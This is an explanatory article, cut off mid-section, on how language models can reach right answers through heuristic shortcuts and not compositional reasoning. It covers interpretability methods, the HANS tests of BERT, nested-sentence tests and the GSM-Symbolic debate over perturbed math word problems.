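# Heuristic shortcuts in place of compositional reasoning in language models

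## What a reasoning shortcut is and how one is detected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give right answers to problems that seem to need several steps of reasoning, such as sums, logic puzzles, and questions that depend on the answer to another question. A model may reach a right answer by *compositional reasoning*, which means computing intermediate results and combining them by rules that apply to any valid input. It may also use a *shortcut*, which skips the computation the task's author meant to require. Both methods give the right answer on familiar problems, so it can be impossible to tell from the answers which one the model used. Researchers therefore test models on unusual problems, where the two methods give different answers, and examine the computation inside the model, which should also differ.

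### From prompt to next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a whole word, a number or a fragment of a word. For example, one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

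$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the model's running representation of a token after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and $f^{l}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward part. An *attention head* copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Without attention, the position of the "=" in "47 + 38 =" would hold nothing about either number.

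The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *MLP neurons*. Each neuron computes a single number from the incoming vector, its activation, and then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by that number. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, write the output as a sum over neurons, which in simplified notation is

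$$f = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

with $a_n$ for the activation and $v_n$ for the fixed vector. So a neuron behaves roughly like a small conditional rule: when a certain pattern is present, push the representation in a certain direction.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. A token whose logit is 3 points higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers can rewrite a logit as a sum of contributions from individual components, with some care over normalization steps, because each layer adds its output to the vector and the conversion to logits is linear. Many small contributions can therefore add up to an answer that no single component computed.

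One trip through the stack is a *forward pass*, and it yields one token. To write more, the model appends that token to the text and runs again. A single pass has only as many sequential steps as the model has layers, and Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning, cite a theoretical result that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems whose computation grows with the input. *Chain of thought* loosens the limit. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each written step becomes input to the later passes. If it has already written "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1", an attention head can simply copy the carry from the text. (Whether the written steps really determine the answer is a separate question, and Pan and colleagues treat it as an open one.)

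### Several ways to get 85

The crudest way to answer a sum such as 47 + 38 is *memorization*, which means storing particular inputs with their answers. A lookup table with the entry "47 + 38 → 85" gets this sum right but can't answer 47 + 39 without another entry. A table for every pair of two-digit numbers needs 8,100 entries, which a large model could easily store, but one for every pair of six-digit numbers needs 810 billion.

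A *heuristic* is a simple rule that maps a partial feature of the input to likely answers and is right only for some inputs. Here are two:

- If one number ends in 7 and the other in 8, favour answers that end in 5.
- If the first number lies between 45 and 50 and the second between 35 and 40, favour answers between 80 and 90.

Neither rule gives an answer by itself, because the last-digit rule favours 5, 15, 25 and so on equally, and the range rule favours eleven numbers. But only 85 ends in 5 and lies between 80 and 90. Suppose each rule is a neuron that adds 3 points to the logit of every answer it favours. Then 85 gets 6 points, no other number gets more than 3, and the model answers correctly. This is a *bag of heuristics*, a collection of many heuristics whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no fixed order of steps. Nikankin and colleagues report neurons roughly like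 these in several pretrained models.

An *algorithm* gives the right answer for every input in its stated domain. The column method taught in schools is one. Someone using it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The carry is an intermediate result, and the method combines it with the tens digits by a rule that works for two numbers of any length. Someone who uses the column method is therefore reasoning compositionally, unlike someone who gets the same answer, 85, from the two heuristics.

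A slightly coarser range rule might respond whenever the first number is between 42 and 51 and the second is between 33 and 43. It would favour every answer from 75 to 94, including both 75 and 85.

| Candidate answer | Points from "ends in 5" | Total with range 80–90 | Total with range 75–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 84 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 85 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bag of heuristics can no longer separate 75 from 85, so any other small influence on the logits determines the answer. If 75 gets a slightly higher logit, perhaps because it is more common in the training text, the model answers 75. Each rule works as it always does, but for this input the rules overlap on both numbers.

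A bag of heuristics could produce the wrong answer 75, but so could a pupil who uses the column method and forgets the carry, so this one mistake does not identify the mechanism. A second sum, 45 + 40, can separate the two. It has nothing to carry, so the pupil gets 85. The "7 and 8" rule does not apply here, but suppose the bag also has a rule that favours answers ending in 5 when one number ends in 5 and the other in 0. Together with the coarse range rule, this again leaves both 75 and 85 as possible answers. Most behavioural tests of shortcuts work this way, by finding inputs on which the candidate mechanisms predict different answers. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a complete table or a sufficiently fine bag of heuristics could be right on every test item. This is why formal criteria for an algorithm require more than a high score.

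### Systematic thought and shortcut learning

The worry predates language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person could master any one sentence without knowing how to say a similar one. They explained systematicity by arguing that sentences and thoughts are made of parts that can be recombined. They held that neural networks give no reason to expect systematicity, although they granted that one could build a rule-following symbol system out of a network.

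That concession leaves an empirical question about any given network, which behaviour can only partly answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language of just four sentences. A list of the four would produce perfectly systematic behaviour but contain no structure. Failures are more informative. They tested a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 on artificial mini-languages and presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It could learn a new word meaning "repeat this *n* times" for *n* from 2 to 8, the range in its training data, but it failed at 9 and at 1, which only requires copying. Nobody had tested people on the same items, so the comparison with humans assumes, very plausibly, that they would succeed.

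*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of shortcuts in general. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same sort but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules (shape, location and number of white pixels) fit the original data equally well, and no amount of further testing on similar data could have told them apart. Telling them apart requires a test *out of distribution*, meaning on inputs that differ from the training data in a stated respect. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when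 a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This is a sensible burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that a shortcut is at work in any particular case, and they say that networks may well acquire high-level abilities.

### Looking inside the model

*Activation patching* measures a component's causal effect on the output by replacing its activity on one input with its activity on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which would go as follows for the running example.

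1. Run the model on "47 + 36 =" and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it on "47 + 38 =", but overwrite one component's activity, say that of a single neuron, with the saved value.
3. See how far the logits have shifted from 85 towards 83.
4. Repeat for each of the other components.

The choice of prompts matters because patching only finds components that respond to the difference between them. The answers 83 and 85 both lie between 80 and 90, so this pair can expose a neuron that tracks the last digit but will miss one that tracks rough size. Patching from "47 + 48 =", whose answer is 95, does the reverse. An experimenter who used only one of these pairs would miss one of the two kinds of heuristic.

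The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from the altered prompt into the original shows which components were necessary for the right answer, while copying from the original into the altered prompt shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different findings. If two neurons are each enough to make the model answer 85, disturbing either one alone changes nothing, and both look unimportant. Overlapping heuristics could easily cause this. The column method, by contrast, needs both the tens digits and the carry, so restoring only one of them does not bring back the answer. More generally, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different patching methods and measures of success could lead to different conclusions in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

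*Ablation* is blunter. The experimenter switches a component off by setting its activity to zero, or fixes it at its average over many prompts, and sees what the model loses. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a neuron. Ablation also serves to check a proposed *circuit*, the subset of components that carries out a given task. Nikankin and colleagues fix everything outside the circuit at its average and compute the circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces alone:

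$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{full}} - N_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $N$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. It is measured with only the circuit intact, with every component averaged out, and with the whole model running. A value near 1 means that the experimenter has found the components that compute the answer, but those components could use either the column method or a bag of heuristics. Telling which still requires finding out what each component responds to.

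In *probing*, the experimenter trains a separate, usually small, classifier to predict some property from the model's internal vectors, such as whether a sum involves a carry, often at each layer in turn. If the probe succeeds on sums it was not trained on, the information is available at that layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's limitations, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a relevant one, that a large probe may learn the task itself. Given vectors that encode 47 and 38, it could compute the carry even if the model never did. Even when the probe has not learned the task, its success shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the experimenter has to intervene by patching or ablation.

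### Four kinds of evidence

Behavioural tests use altered problems to examine what a model's answers depend on. Most use a *perturbation*, a controlled change that preserves the answer or the method of solution, such as new names in a word problem. If accuracy falls, the model was relying at least partly on something that should not matter. Often this is a *surface cue*, which is a word, number or format that correlates with the answer without determining it. The drop may also be due to *contamination*, the presence of test questions or near copies in the training data. Such tests work even on models whose internals companies keep private, but the results are usually consistent with several mechanisms.

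Researchers train small models on controlled tasks to find out what sort of procedure training produces and how far it generalizes beyond the training examples. Because they know every training example, they can tell which test problems are new, which almost nobody can do for a commercial model. However, a small model trained on a toy task may not resemble a large one.

Researchers use the tools just described to find which components of a pretrained network produce an answer and what each contributes. The findings hold for the prompts tested and may not extend to others.

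The newest evidence concerns *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write long chains of thought before they answer. This training may replace shortcuts with general procedures, or it may make the models more reliable mainly on the kinds of problem they were rewarded for solving.

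## Word-overlap heuristics in sentence inference

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." The right answer is "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out and "neutral" if it leaves the matter open. The task seems to require compositional reasoning, because a reader has to work out who did what to whom in each sentence and then compare the two.

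A model can also take the obvious shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. With the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer without any grammar. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it. A *diagnostic test set* collects pairs like this one, on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer. The prediction that a model following the heuristic should get nearly all of them wrong is much more specific than a prediction that it will score somewhat lower.

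### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a set and called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They had reason to suspect that models relied on word overlap. Of the roughly 393,000 sentence pairs in MNLI, the standard training set for the task, 2,158 support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In about half of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", and a model could get these right with a separate rule about "not". Training on MNLI would therefore do little to push a model towards using grammar.

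HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. It targets three heuristics, each a special case of the one before, and each heuristic gives the right answer on half of its pairs. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't rely on knowing what doctors or lawyers usually do.

The strongest model they tested was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT does not write text. Google trained it mainly to fill in missing words, and other researchers then *fine-tune* it, meaning that they train it further on one particular task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. Its HANS results looked like this:

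| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap*: uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| *Subsequence*: is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
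| *Constituent*: is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, so random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored far below that, but only on the pairs where the heuristics fail. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, because crowd workers, who averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

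HANS shows which rule fits BERT's errors but not what BERT was computing, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that its behaviour is consistent with the heuristics. A model that used only the broadest rule, lexical overlap, would fail all three kinds of pair, so the low scores in the other two rows are not evidence of two further heuristics. BERT's accuracy also varied in a way that no pure overlap rule predicts. It scored 0% when subject and object changed places ("The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge") but 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" → "The actor saw the doctor", so it was responding to word order at least some of the time.

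To test whether more counterexamples in training would help, the researchers then added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to roughly 100% in all six cells of the table. Because BERT could have learned the templates instead of the grammar, they also left some templates out of the additions and tested it on those. It scored 84% on sentences that begin with words like "probably", though the additions included none. But when the added passives were all cases of non-entailment, BERT scored 0% on passives that do entail their hypothesis, down from 100% before the additions. It had probably learned a new heuristic, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

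### A hundred copies of BERT

All of this describes one trained model, which is a poor guide to how another will behave. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

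The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own questions, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. One copy scored 0% and another 66% on subject-object swaps, the easiest of these pairs for a person. Scores varied less on the other kinds of counterexample and were mostly low, with no copy above 14% on subsequence pairs.

So the same architecture and the same data can lead to different rules. The researchers think many solutions fit MNLI about equally well, so chance decides which one a training run reaches. Consistent with this, a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), reports that the copies that do well on lexical overlap and the copies that fail lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that blending the weights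 of a good copy with those of a bad one gives a worse model than either. That looks more like two kinds of solution than one solution learned to different degrees.

It also means that a claim such as "BERT uses the overlap heuristic" requires evidence from several training runs. The original HANS study's score of 0% on swaps was low but not extremely unusual, since the 100 copies averaged only 19%.

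### What the generalizing parts share with the rest

If some copies of BERT learn a heuristic and others learn something better, a single copy may contain both as competing subnetworks, with training determining which one prevails. Researchers had already used this idea to explain how small networks trained on arithmetic-like tasks can switch from memorizing to applying a general rule. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested it on BERT.

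They fine-tuned BERT long enough for it to partly generalize. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off early, while accuracy on HANS began to rise much later and reached 86.7% on subject-object swaps (but only 33% on clauses after "if"). They then froze the model and searched for *subnetworks*, sets of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduce the full model's answers when the output of every other component is replaced with its average. They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds.

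With half of the components removed, every subnetwork stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" clauses ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS. The part of BERT that is enough for a respectable MNLI score therefore behaves like the heuristics.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all, whereas rival subnetworks should have few components in common. The same nine were already in versions of the model saved before it began to generalize. Four of them attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, which is what detecting word overlap would require. Most of the others do similarly simple things, such as attending to the neighbouring word. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the *heuristic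 core*.

Ablating one of the nine heads in the heuristic core cut accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, and ablating three cut it to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by only 3 points. Ablating a head outside the core lowered swap accuracy by half a point on average. The heads that learned to override the heuristic evidently depend on the output of the heads that compute it. This makes sense because a model has to match each word with its repeat in the other sentence before it can detect that "doctor" and "president" have changed places, and the overlap heads do the matching.

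The number of components the model needed also grew as it began to generalize, which suggests that training added new parts to the core and did not switch to a different solution. A heuristic can therefore be part of a better procedure. Finding a component that computes a shallow feature does not show that the model's answer is a shortcut, because that depends on what later components do with the feature. The evidence on this point is weaker, since the study did not trace what the additional heads compute, and a model that still gets two thirds of the "if" clauses wrong has hardly learned a general procedure for entailment. The main results held in two other models of the period, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but the researchers warn against applying them to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

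### HANS since then

Small fine-tuned classifiers still fail HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of counterexample. Among its shortcut-removal methods that leave the entailment pairs intact, the best raises these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%, though the lexical-overlap score still varies by about 18 points between training runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that answer is correct for only half of them.

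These results are weak evidence about current chatbots, which answer such questions from a prompt and have learned from far more than MNLI. A high HANS score from a chatbot would also be hard to interpret, because the sentences and templates have been public since 2019 and may be in its training data. A better test for newer models needs new sentences and, preferably, a way to increase the difficulty until a model is likely to use a shortcut.

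### Nested sentences

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over." The last noun goes with the first verb, so the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. Each nesting level adds a noun and a verb, so a sentence with six levels has seven nouns followed by seven verbs. People rarely write such sentences, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

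The suspected heuristic is to pair each noun with a verb that usually goes with it. In half of the 360 sentences this works, because the events are plausible. For the other half, the researchers gave each noun the typical verb of the next noun in the list, so that horses trumpet and mailmen prescribe medicine. The grammar is the same, but the heuristic now points to a definite wrong answer. The 9,720 questions come in three grades:

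- Easy questions ask what someone did, or who did something to them.
- Medium questions ask how many entities there are, or what "the entity that was startled" did.
- Hard questions ask for the chain of events that led to an action, or for its consequences.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, each with a *thinking* counterpart that writes out a long chain of thought first (for DeepSeek, the reasoning model R1). At level 1, plausibility made little difference to the easy questions, and Claude without thinking got 99% on plausible sentences and 95% on implausible ones. By level 6 it made a large difference:

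| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, level 6 | Plausible, no thinking | Implausible, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Hard | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Most of the evidence for the heuristic comes from the easy questions, where Claude without thinking lost 38 points when the events stopped making sense. That drop is hard to explain if Claude was following the grammar. Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude over all levels and question types, but this is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where the average gap is about 8 points because the medium and hard questions show almost no gap.

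Implausibility may not explain all 38 points either. The implausible sentences also use more unusual verbs, such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at", and in a string of seven it is harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins. The researchers reasonably reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, but this doesn't address the boundaries between verbs. Examining the wrong answers would help, because a model using the heuristic should pick a particular verb. In one case they print, a bicycle orbits an ambulance according to the grammar, but Gemini, with thinking on, answered that the bicycle "cycled around". This is the predicted error, but it is only one example.

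Thinking helped a great deal, though not always with the same problem. On the hard questions about plausible sentences, Claude's score rose from 18.0% to 58.8%. Those questions had shown hardly any plausibility gap without thinking, so the gain probably reflects better tracking of a long chain of events rather than less reliance on the heuristic. Nesting also didn't cause all of the original difficulty, since Claude scored only 44.5% on hard questions at level 1, with two nouns. On the easy questions, the plausibility gap shrank from 38 points to 3. A model that can write down "the truck hit the car" before moving on no longer has to match all seven pairs at once, and it has less need to guess from what trucks usually do.

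The other two models improved less evenly. On easy level-6 questions, Gemini's gap fell from 22 points to 10, while DeepSeek's fell only from 26 to 21, even though its accuracy on plausible sentences nearly doubled. On hard questions, DeepSeek's gap grew from 2 points to 17. Thinking therefore made these models more accurate but didn't remove the influence of plausibility. Plausibility also influences people when they judge syllogisms, but it is unclear whether it does so with nested sentences, because the study's human comparison had only three participants per sentence and stopped at level 4.

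## Grade-school word problems with changed names, numbers and clauses

Much of the argument over whether language models reason concerns grade-school arithmetic word problems. The standard collection is GSM8K ("Grade School Math 8K"), which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. Its 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems need only the four basic operations, though usually several in a row. The whole collection is public, so models may have been trained on the test problems (contamination). A high score could therefore come from a general procedure, a remembered template for each type of problem, or remembered answers.

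To try to separate these possibilities, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates in *GSM-Symbolic*. One original problem has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. Its template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range of allowed values, and adds conditions that keep the answer valid. The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and arranged the 5,000 questions in 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem. All variants of a problem are solved the same way, so a model with a general method should score about the same on every set.

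GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and told the model to think step by step, so the results apply to answers reached through written chains of thought, not to answers from a single forward pass.

Other researchers had already altered GSM8K. In 2023, Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into its problems to make GSM-IC. In 2024, Li and colleagues made GSM-Plus by applying eight kinds of change, including new numbers and unnecessary information. The same year, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, to check whether models had overfitted to the original.

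### Names, numbers and clauses

These are the average scores of five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
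| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

When the researchers changed only the names, a model's score on the originals usually lay near the middle of its scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and made them vary more, and changing both did slightly more damage again. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that every model declined, but their own figures include two small rises, for Llama3-8B-instruct and o1-mini. (Several base models also have exactly the same figures as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error, so single entries need some caution.)

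Adding clauses lowered accuracy far more. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second added clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

An added clause changes both the answer and the work needed to reach it, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used so far. Even a solver with a general method would do worse on longer problems if it made occasional mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added clause, which they take as a sign of pattern matching. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, kept 79% of its accuracy after the first added clause and 69% of what remained after the second. These two figures would be equal if every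 clause carried the same risk of error. But clauses differ in difficulty, and the researchers note that one clause need not mean one step, so the faster decline is weak evidence of pattern matching.

Their overall hypothesis is that models try to reproduce the reasoning steps they saw in training rather than reason logically. The results for changed numbers fit this rather poorly. Every variant needs the same steps as its public original, so a model that had stored those steps and filled in the new numbers would do well on all 50 sets. Such a model should fail when the steps change, or when a misleading remark makes the problem seem to need a different step.

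### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of adding irrelevant remarks to word problems in a set they call GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

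One would expect this error from a surface cue, since nearly every number in a school problem has a use and a phrase like "but five of them" often comes before a subtraction. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The strongest model, o1-preview, still fell to 77.4%. In one problem, it had to add up a shopping bill and was told that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total was $291, but it took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

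One objection to GSM-NoOp is that a reasonable reader may think the added remark is there for a purpose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this objection. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post uses a rebuilt version, for which Claude Opus 4.6 added a remark to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. GPT-5.5 then judged the remarks in 945 usable questions and passed only 117 as irrelevant. One rejected remark said that a review had turned three of a basketball player's 3-pointers into 2-pointers, which plausibly changes his total.

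On the unfiltered questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. On the 117 filtered ones, the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) lost at most about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the original finding no longer describes leading models. But GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, was also in Apple's study, and it too showed no clear drop once the doubtful remarks were removed. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the test than of progress since 2024.

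The filter may also have removed hard cases along with unfair ones. A remark that tempts a solver to do an extra calculation is likely to look ambiguous to another language model. One remark that passed, that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, would tempt hardly anyone. The drop still vanished when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, so the result doesn't depend on the first model's strictness.

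Ambiguity also does not easily explain one of Apple's follow-up experiments. The researchers replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the irrelevant remark. These examples should have helped a model that was only unsure what the questioner wanted, but Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Surface cues therefore remain a plausible explanation for much of the drop in accuracy among small models from 2024, though the case is much weaker for GPT-4o and later models.

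### How much variation chance would produce

Mirzadeh and colleagues also highlighted how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets, which differed only in names and numbers. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

Suppose a model has an 85% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score is

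$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. Over 50 sets, the gap between the best and the worst score averages about 4.5 standard deviations, which is 16 points. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least as large as the ones that Mirzadeh and colleagues found.

The expected gap is smaller if some questions are easier than others. If the model always gets 70 of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 30, it still averages 85%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.7 points and the expected gap falls to about 12. Gaps of 12 to 15 points are unremarkable in both cases.

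Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They found that the observed scores generally varied less than independent guesses with a fixed success rate would. They also argued that some variation is harmless, because a model can plan the right steps and still make an arithmetic mistake, as people do.

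Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They argue that a true reasoner should get a given question always right or always wrong, whatever names appear in it. Gemma2-9B got some questions right with some names and wrong with others. This is a better argument than the one from the gaps, because new names leave the arithmetic unchanged, and it shows that irrelevant details affect the model's answers. But since average scores hardly moved, new names must have turned wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. A model that follows a general method unreliably could produce the same pattern.

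### Whether the average drop is real

The drop in average score from the originals to the variants needs a separate test. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it statistically significant for most models, but their test treated the score on the originals as exact, even though it comes from only 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, which got 88 of them right, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its average of 82.1% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but dispute those assumptions.

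Comparing the originals and the variants as two unrelated samples wastes information, however, because each variant shares a template with one original. Ivanova and colleagues recognized that an analysis by template would be better but did not have the data for it. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a *mixed-effects model* to each one's answers. In simplified notation, it is

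$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 V + u_t$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $V$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and $u_t$ allows template $t$ to be easier or harder than average. The coefficient $b_1$ then measures how much the rewriting matters once the difficulty of each template is taken out. To see how uncertain it was, the researchers fitted the model 2,000 times to random resamples of the templates.

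Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. That count may be slightly too high because it isn't corrected for running 20 tests, which would yield about one false positive if nothing had changed. The other 12 models may have declined a little, since 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points. So the result undermines the claim of a general decline but doesn't show that most models are robust.

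The study by Długosz and colleagues also has a narrow scope. It tested only open models with at most 30 billion parameters, none newer than those in the original study. It left out the added-clause and GSM-NoOp sets, where the largest drops occurred.

### Contamination, arithmetic and surface cues

A real drop in accuracy could come from contamination, which would inflate the score on the originals, or from harder arithmetic in the variants. It would be evidence of a shortcut in problem solving only if the changes had removed a surface cue that the model relied on.

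Contamination fits the contrast between names and numbers well. A model that has memorized the answer 14 to the toy problem will still be right if only the names change, but not if the numbers do. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 6 points could come from just six memorized answers to problems it would otherwise have got wrong. But memorized answers can't explain how it got 82% of the new variants right, so we can infer little from contamination about the method a model uses on unfamiliar numbers.

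The argument that the variants have harder arithmetic began with the toy problem. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the problem's template could not generate the original, because the template draws the total from 100 to 500 (the original has 62) and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200 (the original has 14). Using the models' accuracy on plain additions, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the estimated difference was under 1 point, and its score did not fall. This is only one template of 100, but Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants generally have larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported.

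They then measured the "number load" of each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in it as digits:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

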